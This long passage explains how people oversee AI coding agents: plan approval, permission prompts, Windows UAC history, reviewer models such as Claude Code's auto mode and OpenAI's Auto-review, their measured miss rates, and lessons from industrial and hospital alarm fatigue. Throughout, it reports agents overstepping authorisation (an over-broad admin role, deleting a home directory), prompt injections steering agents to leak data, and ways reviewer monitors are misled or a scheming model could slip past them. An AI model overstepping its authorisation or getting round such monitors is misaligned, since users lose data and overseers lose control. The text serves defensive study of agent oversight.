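The study doesn't show whether users are supervising better or just less, because it didn't measure how many harmful actions each style of supervision stopped. Both are probably happening. Watching only works if the user notices a problem in time or can undo the result. The median turn (the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops) is about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A deletion on the shared drive could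 be over in a second. Users can safely review edits to version-controlled code afterward, but they need to check an email or a payment before it is sent.

Anthropic advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for reversible actions but less convincing for the small share that nobody can reverse, where asking beforehand may be the only useful check.

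### Approving a plan or a step

People who no longer read individual commands might still read something larger. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files and writes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users give plans more scrutiny, and that many click through permission prompts by reflex. (The post argues for replacing those prompts, and also covers an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.)

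Some of the gap may arise because a plan covers many steps. If each step independently had a 3% chance of being one the user would refuse, a 16-step plan would contain at least one such step about 39% of the time. Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a single action. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the negative answer to a plan as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. A user might choose it because the plan is unsafe, or because they'd prefer a different layout for the settings page. People who use plan mode may also want a discussion more than most users do. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch danger in them.

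Users do seem better able to apply their particular knowledge when they review a plan than when they approve individual commands. From "delete all exports from before July", a user can tell fairly easily whether the agent has understood what they meant by "old", but not from `rm -r old-exports`. The user is also asked before the work is half finished, so refusing disrupts less.

But approving a plan means approving commands the agent hasn't written yet. The plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, or an instruction an attacker has planted in a file it will read. In Claude Code, approval can also remove later checks. The first approval option normally starts auto mode, or bypass mode if the user launched the session with that enabled. Users who want to see each edit have to choose a separate option.

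Another option is to keep asking the user about individual steps but show what each step would complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

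Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words, participants approved 24%. This last improvement is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Most of the benefit came from giving people more information rather than from organising it better.

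With the fuller prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. Half a minute is reasonable before sending financial data to an outsider but too long before every shell command. The participants also saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert. Still, the results suggest using a plan to establish what the user meant and a detailed prompt for the few later actions that are hard to undo.

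### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft tried asking the user on a much larger scale in Windows Vista, released in 2007. Most people had been using Windows with full administrator rights, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights, and User Account Control (UAC) dimmed the screen and asked for approval when a program needed more. *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, by the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich, gives installing software, changing the system time and opening firewall ports as examples of operations that need administrator rights.

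Microsoft had reviewed these operations one by one and made some of them available without administrator rights. Windows XP had treated changing the time zone like changing the clock, so travelling employees needed administrator rights to see their appointments at the right hour. Security protocols depend on the clock but not on how the computer displays it, so Vista let ordinary users change the time zone.

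The prompts were unpopular. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, quotes users who complained about having to confirm what they had just told the computer to do. Prompts appeared in 50% of sessions in Vista's first months, and later in 33%. Users approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after the first major update, so fewer prompts did not make them more selective. High approval alone doesn't prove inattention, since people had usually started the installation they were approving. A laboratory study gives better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, 83% could explain the reason.

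UAC had a clearer effect on software makers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, as developers stopped requiring administrator rights their programs didn't need. Windows itself still produced about 40% of all prompts.

In January 2009, Microsoft announced four settings for Windows 7 in *User Account Control (UAC)*. The new default still asked the user when other programs tried to change the system, but no longer when the user changed Windows settings. It exempted most Windows components if they carried Windows' own digital signature and were in a protected folder. Microsoft did not exempt the command prompt because it can run any script, which is the same problem as a saved rule for `python`.

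Microsoft had tested the default on two groups of users. DeVaan, a senior Microsoft engineer, reports in *Update on UAC* that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 1 in 7 sessions had more than two prompts under the old behaviour and 1 in 24 under the new one, with no meaningful difference in malware infections. DeVaan gave neither the size of the groups nor the number of infections, so the groups may have been too small, or infections too rare, to show a difference.

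Because the UAC level was itself a Windows setting, changing it no longer produced a prompt under the new default. A program could send fake keystrokes to the control panel and turn off all future warnings without the user knowing. DeVaan defended the design in February 2009, arguing that a malicious program would already have to be running on the computer and that UAC was never meant as a security boundary. Many of the readers who replied were happy with the default and wanted only one exception, a prompt for changes to the UAC level. One compared the situation to having a guest, who may take a drink from the fridge but shouldn't remove the lock from the bedroom door. Another reader doubted that an extra prompt would help, since a malicious installer usually gets administrator rights anyway and could then change the setting directly.

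Microsoft agreed to change the design about three hours after defending it, according to istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009), a post on the blog that had publicised the flaw. In *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, the company promised to protect the control panel from fake keystrokes and to ask for confirmation of any change to the UAC level. It compared the setting to a password, which people can change only by entering the old one. The critics had the better argument, because a prompt that most people would see once, if ever, adds almost no burden and protects all the other prompts. Claude Code's protection of its own settings files follows similar reasoning, though users can switch to auto mode with a keystroke and no confirmation.

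Microsoft still refused to let users exempt programs of their choice from the prompts, though they had been asking for this since the Vista beta. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich acknowledges their annoyance but explains that exemptions would give developers less reason to fix their software, and that an installer approved once could add its own program to the list of exempt programs. The "Don't ask again" option in coding agents gives users roughly what Microsoft refused to provide.

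## The view that a second model should judge each action in context

A reviewer model can compare every command with what the user asked for. A written rule is applied consistently, but it doesn't take the request into account. The user knows what the task is for, but by the hundredth command may be approving prompts without reading them.

In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An operator could hardly forbid that role outright, because administrators sometimes need it. The action was wrong because it went far beyond the request, and the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode caught the mismatch.

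Another argument supports keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision on its own. The drawback is that decisions become less predictable, since a model may judge the same command differently another time.

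### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers. The first consists of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions allowed by the user's saved rules. These run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder make up the second tier, and they also skip review because the user can inspect them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the disk.

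A broad allow rule could defeat this arrangement by exempting the most dangerous commands from review. In auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that effectively permit anything, such as those allowing every shell command or every `python` command. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can still let through a destructive argument that the user didn't foresee. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes most of this gap by suspending all allow rules for shell commands, but each shell command then has to wait for the second model's decision.

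The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again in the second stage, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so this slower reasoning is rarely needed. The second stage can clear a harmless action that the first one flagged, but it never runs on a dangerous action that the first one passed.

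When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three consecutive denials, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, and users can't change either limit. Automated runs have no user to ask, so Claude Code originally ended them when they reached a limit. According to Anthropic's current manual, it now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient, but it makes the limit a weaker defence against an agent that keeps trying to get around blocks.

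### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there. When Anthropic tested adding the prose and the outputs, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

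Without the outputs, the reviewer can't determine where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether a query returned that name or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since added a rule for one case of this. If a forced recursive deletion targets a shell variable whose value came only from earlier output, the reviewer blocks it until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full.

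Anthropic has also given the reviewer back a few facts that a program can supply safely. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. A separate probe scans tool outputs for attempts to hijack the agent and, if it finds one, adds a warning before the agent reads the output. To succeed, a planted instruction has to get past the probe, influence the agent, and produce an action that seems to fit the user's request.

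Delegation creates another gap. When one agent assigns work to a second, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its whole history.

With these limits, the reviewer would probably block `rm -r old-exports` on both the scratch disk and the shared drive. Both deletions would destroy files that existed before the session, and "clear out some old files" is too general to count as the specific approval that its default rules require. If the user had asked to delete `old-exports` by name, the reviewer would probably allow both. A listing of the folder would reveal last year's client reports, but the reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, so someone would have to tell it what is on the drive.

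### The policy in the prompt

The reviewer's instructions consist of a fixed template with three slots. The template tells it to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script. The template also explains how to interpret authorisation and in what order to apply the rules. The slots contain the policy itself:

- The environment slot describes which repositories, domains and storage the reviewer should trust. By default, it trusted only the current code repository at launch.
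- The block rules list the actions to stop. The original defaults had more than twenty, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, and bypassing review on shared systems.
- The allow exceptions describe harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

Anthropic now divides the block rules into hard and soft denials. A hard denial, such as the default rule against sending private data outside the organisation, applies whatever the user says. An allow exception can override a soft denial, as can a user message that directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

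Entries in the slots are ordinary prose. For example, an operator could write that `/Volumes/Team` holds the only copies of client reports and that the agent must never delete them. Unlike a pattern that matches `rm`, this rule could stop a Python script that removes the same folder. The rule would work only if the reviewer correctly identified what the script did, so Anthropic recommends a conventional deny rule for anything that must never run.

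### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published results for each stage when it introduced auto mode. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
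| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false-positive rate is fairly precise. It corresponds to about 40 wrongly blocked calls, and sampling error alone would put the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% is much less certain, because it represents about nine missed actions out of 52. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

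(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The reviewer missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so its true miss rate could be anywhere in a confidence interval from 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the way Anthropic chose the cases adds uncertainty. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this test set, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

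The amount of harm that gets through also depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the published rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them, miss two, and block 40 harmless actions. Most blocks would be mistakes, though the agent would usually only need to retry. If 100 of the actions were dangerous, about 17 would get through, even with the same reviewer accuracy.

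This frequency can change whenever a vendor releases a new agent model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, although the rates remained low. OpenAI later reported in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. An operator who switches models may therefore need to measure the risk again, even if the reviewer stays the same.

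### Reading too much consent into earlier words

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one.

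Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. The two stages receive the same material and differ only in their final instruction, so the extra misses come from replacing "block when in doubt" with careful reasoning. That reasoning also removes most of the false positives, which is presumably why Anthropic accepts the extra misses.

Models can interpret authorisation well when someone has written it down clearly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewer configurations on 160 cases that kept the operation the same but varied the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden after someone revoked it. Two configurations got every case right. Others did badly, and one approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests because it judged whether content was harmful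 instead of whether anyone had permission. A coding session rarely contains anything as clear as a written delegation, so the reviewer has to work out how much a casual remark authorises, and two people might disagree about that too.

Adding a second reviewer can prevent wrongful approvals, but it can also block many lawful requests. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues' best reviewer wrongly approved only one. Adding a second reviewer with veto power removed that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues also warn against counting every block as a correct decision. In one setup, a small model failed to produce a usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. Each failure blocked the operation, so the setup looked safe even though the model had judged few of the cases.

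A second model can also give too much weight to clear consent. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction to make that call appeared in the user's own input. This makes sense if the user owns the files, but it is less reassuring on the shared drive, where the user may describe the deletion exactly without having the right to authorise it.

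Anthropic says that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. Auto mode is much better than bypass mode, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. The company does not recommend replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job in Codex but covers fewer actions. It reviews requests to leave the sandbox and certain other calls that need approval, such as visits to new websites. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Auto-review denied seven of those requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

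This design relies heavily on the sandbox. If `old-exports` is inside a folder where Codex may write, the reviewer never sees the deletion. If it is outside, the reviewer has more evidence than Anthropic's does. OpenAI gives the reviewer relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and lets it run read-only checks. The reviewer could find the client reports this way before deciding, although OpenAI says it rarely runs such checks. The extra evidence also gives attackers and the agent more opportunities to influence the verdict. Codex stops the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

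Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases (90.3% recall). Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so it isn't possible to calculate an interval like the one for auto mode. They report 99.3% recall for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in content the agent reads), but 90.2% when they include destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to block.

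The 9.7% doesn't show that Auto-review is more accurate than auto mode, because Anthropic's 17% came from real actions that had a plausible connection to what the user wanted. On the synthetic data leaks, Anthropic's reviewer missed only 5.7%. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would allow, but not that the approvals were right.

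Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their tests, people and AI systems misled it into approving commands, and the researchers don't expect systems of this kind ever to offer deterministic guarantees. They also say it shouldn't count as protection against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

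Even so, a boundary with a reviewer may prevent some ordinary accidents. In July, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. The agent had tried to use the variable `$HOME` for a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often with full access and with both the sandbox and Auto-review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is hard to say how much difference these protections made without knowing how many people used each setting.

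### Later figures for both systems

The original results come from reviewers that have since changed. Anthropic tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but now normally uses Sonnet 5. OpenAI initially used GPT-5.4 Thinking for Auto-review, but Vaughan's blog post *The End of Code Review?* (2026) reports that a specialised model had replaced it by June.

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. Willison noted that it would not have prevented the other 11%. The sample is large enough to put the miss rate between about 9% and 13%, but the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's 52 earlier cases are probably a better guide to the harder problem of judging actions that seem helpful.

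Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, including whether a repository was public or contained uncommitted work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

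Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each one ten times. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. It is also hard to judge auto mode's reviewer from these results, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

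Some outside results for auto mode are much worse. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a false-negative rate as high as 81%.

### Checking what a command does

A reviewer that interprets consent perfectly can still approve a harmful command if it lacks information about what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a project file. The same command can delete temporary files and rebuild the program in one project but delete the source code in another.

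Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs each command before a reviewer decides whether to approve it. It gives the reviewer a short report of what the command changed, which sensitive files it read, and whether it tried to use the network. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

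To test the system, the researchers prepared 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same reviewer model gave very different results depending on the evidence it received.

| What the reviewer receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
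| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm, but the reviewer was still so uncertain that it also blocked most of the safe commands. With Claude Code's auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in this test. Wu and colleagues had replaced its usual reviewer model with one from OpenAI, so they weren't testing the product as people use it. When they replaced auto mode with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewer model, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks.

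Caper can undo only what happens inside its isolated workspace. If the command deleted files on a real network drive, restoring the snapshot wouldn't bring them back, so an operator would first have to give the agent a copy to work on. An attacker might also write a tool that behaves well on its first run, and Wu and colleagues didn't test for that.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Auto mode and Auto-review both allow or deny an action, and usually involve the user only after a denial. For `rm -r old-exports`, the best response may be to ask the user first. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small reviewer model to choose between executing an action, asking the user, and refusing. The reviewer should ask when an action is acceptable in principle but its target or purpose is unclear, and refuse when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user intended.

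The model gives each answer a probability. If "refuse" is at least as likely as either of the others, the system refuses. Otherwise, it compares the probability of "execute", pE, with the probability of "ask", pA:

q = pE / (pE + pA)

The action runs if q reaches a threshold the operator sets; otherwise, the system asks the user. Raising the threshold produces more questions but can't turn a refusal into an approval. In the researchers' tests, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system. This fits the rule p × H × d > c, since a mistake with passwords does more harm and justifies more interruptions.

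On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry chose the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. Safety Sentry asked an unnecessary question for 5% of the actions that should have run, and ran 5% of the actions that needed a question. Some of its lead probably comes from familiarity with the researchers' labels, because it had trained on similar examples and the general-purpose models had not. On an email service that the researchers kept out of the training data, its lead shrank to four points (85% against 81%), and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%.

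Chen and colleagues also gave the reviewer short descriptions of the user. A cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while a permissive one might have approved routine work in advance. On pairs of cases where the description changed the right answer, Safety Sentry's accuracy was 88.4% without the description and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. A reviewer can therefore classify the same action as sensitive for one user but not for another without anyone writing separate rules, provided the descriptions stay accurate.

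Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. In their system, a model writes a policy for the task before the agent starts, and an ordinary program then enforces it. The policy includes limits taken from the user's request, such as a maximum payment, and expected totals for tool calls based on similar tasks.

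When an agent exceeds an expected total, the program prompts it to reconsider and raises the limit by half. After three interventions, the limit is more than three times its starting value. This avoids repeatedly interrupting a task that is simply longer than usual, but it also allows a higher total for an agent that persists. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

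### Who decides when a model reviews

With a reviewer model, several parties share the decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the template and the default rules, and can change them in any release. Auto mode once blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, but now normally allows it. The operator can add entries to the template's slots, and users can't remove them. However, a user's allow exception can override the operator's soft denials, though not hard denials or conventional deny rules. The reviewer model then interprets the prose rules for each command.

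The agent can also help write the policy. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user hasn't described any trusted environment, Claude Code offers to draft the description. Anthropic says Claude Code bases the draft on project files, existing settings, and the hosts and commands from recent sessions. The user has to accept or reject the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only after accepting it. A user who wants the blocks to stop may not read the draft closely.

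The six cybersecurity agencies' rule is that the agent should not decide when an action needs human approval. Whether a reviewer model satisfies this rule depends partly on what counts as the agent. Auto mode largely complies if the agent is the model carrying out the task, because a separate model makes the decision. But if the agent is the whole automated system, auto mode complies only where a person has written a rule that sends the action to a human. Software decides whether all other actions run, and a person may never hear about them.

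The purpose of the agencies' rule supports the stricter reading. A separate reviewer does protect the decision from an agent that is persistent about finishing its task, especially when the reviewer can't read the agent's arguments. It gives less protection against mistakes that both models are likely to make. An overeager agent reads too much permission into a vague request, and when auto mode wrongly approves an action, it has typically made the same error. In some configurations, the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent. The reviewer also takes guidance from `CLAUDE.md`, which isn't on Anthropic's list of protected files, so the agent can apparently edit it without review.

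An operator can satisfy the stricter reading by deciding in advance which actions must always go to a person and writing explicit ask rules for them. Deletions on the shared drive would be a sensible candidate. The reviewer model could then handle the many actions nobody anticipated. Without it, those actions would often be left to a user who has stopped reading approval prompts or to an agent in bypass mode.

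## Do people who are asked often still judge?

A permission prompt works only if the user reads it. People who rely on prompts assume that most users will, while people who would have a reviewer model decide instead assume that most users soon stop. Coding agents are too new to have produced much evidence, but control rooms and hospitals have relied for decades on people responding to frequent warnings. When many of these warnings need no response, people pay less attention to them, which is known as alarm fatigue.

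### Alarm limits in control rooms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists several failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the displays gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The large number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective. According to HSE's full investigation report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every 2.4 seconds.

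At that rate, even an alert person could not have judged each alarm. This is overload rather than fatigue. A single coding agent rarely causes overload because it stops at each prompt and waits for an answer, but someone supervising a dozen agents at once might come closer to it.

Five years later, an association of industrial equipment users published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm design whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, notes that plants often copy their targets directly from these documents. A table from Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical values for each operator:

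| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms from the 10 most frequent sources | About 1% to 5% | Over 20% |
| Share of alarms ranked high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

ABB, another maker of control systems, gives EEMUA 191's benchmarks as less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation and under 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. The Milford Haven operators faced about 25 times the benchmark for an upset. Plants can also far exceed these limits in ordinary running. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting the number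 of alarms to roughly a tenth.

The daily target is equivalent to 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, so a heavy user of a coding agent could exceed the limit for someone whose whole job is to watch a plant. An alarm should also mean more than most prompts do. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A prompt about `npm test` would not meet that definition, since the user only has to say yes.

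The limits on priority address a different fault. If a third of all alarms have the top rank, the rank no longer helps anyone decide what to deal with first. In a university thesis that compared a company's alarms with the standards, Hills found that engineers ranked alarms as high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. Engineers have an incentive to do this because they may have to answer for an accident if they rank an alarm too low, while one extra high-priority alarm makes the ranking only slightly less useful.

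### Hospital monitors

Intensive care alarms are more like permission prompts, because they arrive steadily for months and most need no response. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults. Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms. Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, report that the earlier study recorded 2,558,760 alarms of all kinds and that 88.8% of the checked rhythm alarms were false.

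Smaller studies found similar results. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study in which observers followed 2,942 alarms over 298 hours and judged 86% false, 6% true but irrelevant, and 8% clinically significant. That is about ten alarms an hour, of which fewer than one was clinically significant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a children's unit where staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week. Only 5% led to a change in treatment, and another 26% came from the staff's own handling of the patient or equipment. It also cites a count at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, where one intensive care unit averaged 771 alerts per bed per day, or about one every two minutes.

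Nurses often fail to investigate alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of a training manual, nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before the training, meaning they checked what the alarm was, interpreted it, and then treated the cause or told a doctor. They silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off the rest without investigating. After the training, the effective share rose to 46.9%, but more than half of the alarms still got no proper response.

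Hospitals have also tried changing the alarms. One transplant and cardiac unit switched off several rhythm alarms, added a ten-second delay to the low-oxygen alarm, turned down the volume of less urgent alarms, and trained its nurses. It also tightened a few alarm limits. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that these steps were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

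Reducing the number of alarms is easier than knowing whether the reduction is safe. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates what would happen if the unit slightly lowered three alarm thresholds and waited ten seconds before sounding an alarm.

| Alarm | Threshold change | Fewer alarms from the new threshold | From the delay | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
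| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

These are upper limits, since some patients who triggered the old alarm would have gone on to trigger the new one. The paper also cites a survey in which anaesthetists named reasonable thresholds for the same alarms, averaging 88% for oxygen, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats per minute for heart rate. The new oxygen threshold would match their judgment, but the other two would move further from it. A unit that looked only at the number of alarms would count all three changes as improvements.

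*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a Mayo Clinic project that guarded against this mistake. The team aimed to cut one type of oxygen alarm from 14 to 7 per patient-hour, and also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed in the target range. An operator who removes permission prompts could likewise track how many files users later have to restore.

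A delay removes alarms that resolve themselves and, unlike a looser threshold, doesn't change what counts as dangerous. A system like Caper, which runs a command in a snapshot of the workspace before anyone decides whether to allow it, could do something similar for agents. If the operator used it to filter prompts, the user would be asked only about commands that turned out to change something important.

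### Ranking drug alerts by severity

Drug-interaction alerts resemble permission prompts more closely than monitor alarms do. They appear when a doctor is about to order a drug that may react badly with another, and the doctor can usually dismiss the alert and order the drug anyway. Hospitals differ in how they classify these alerts, so researchers can test whether the classification affects what doctors do.

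*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts over a year at two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One centre displayed the alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike.

| Alerts that doctors complied with | Ranked by severity | All shown alike |
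|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The most severe alerts at the first centre were hard stops, which means the software would not let doctors order the two drugs together, so the 100% figure is not evidence that doctors paid attention. Without hard stops, doctors at the other centre overrode two thirds of the alerts for the most dangerous combinations.

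The moderate alerts are the better test because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Compliance with them was almost three times as high at the hospital that ranked its alerts. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the study, suggests that doctors there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That may be right, but the two hospitals differ in many other ways, and the data can't separate the effect of fewer interruptions from the effect of making serious alerts look different.

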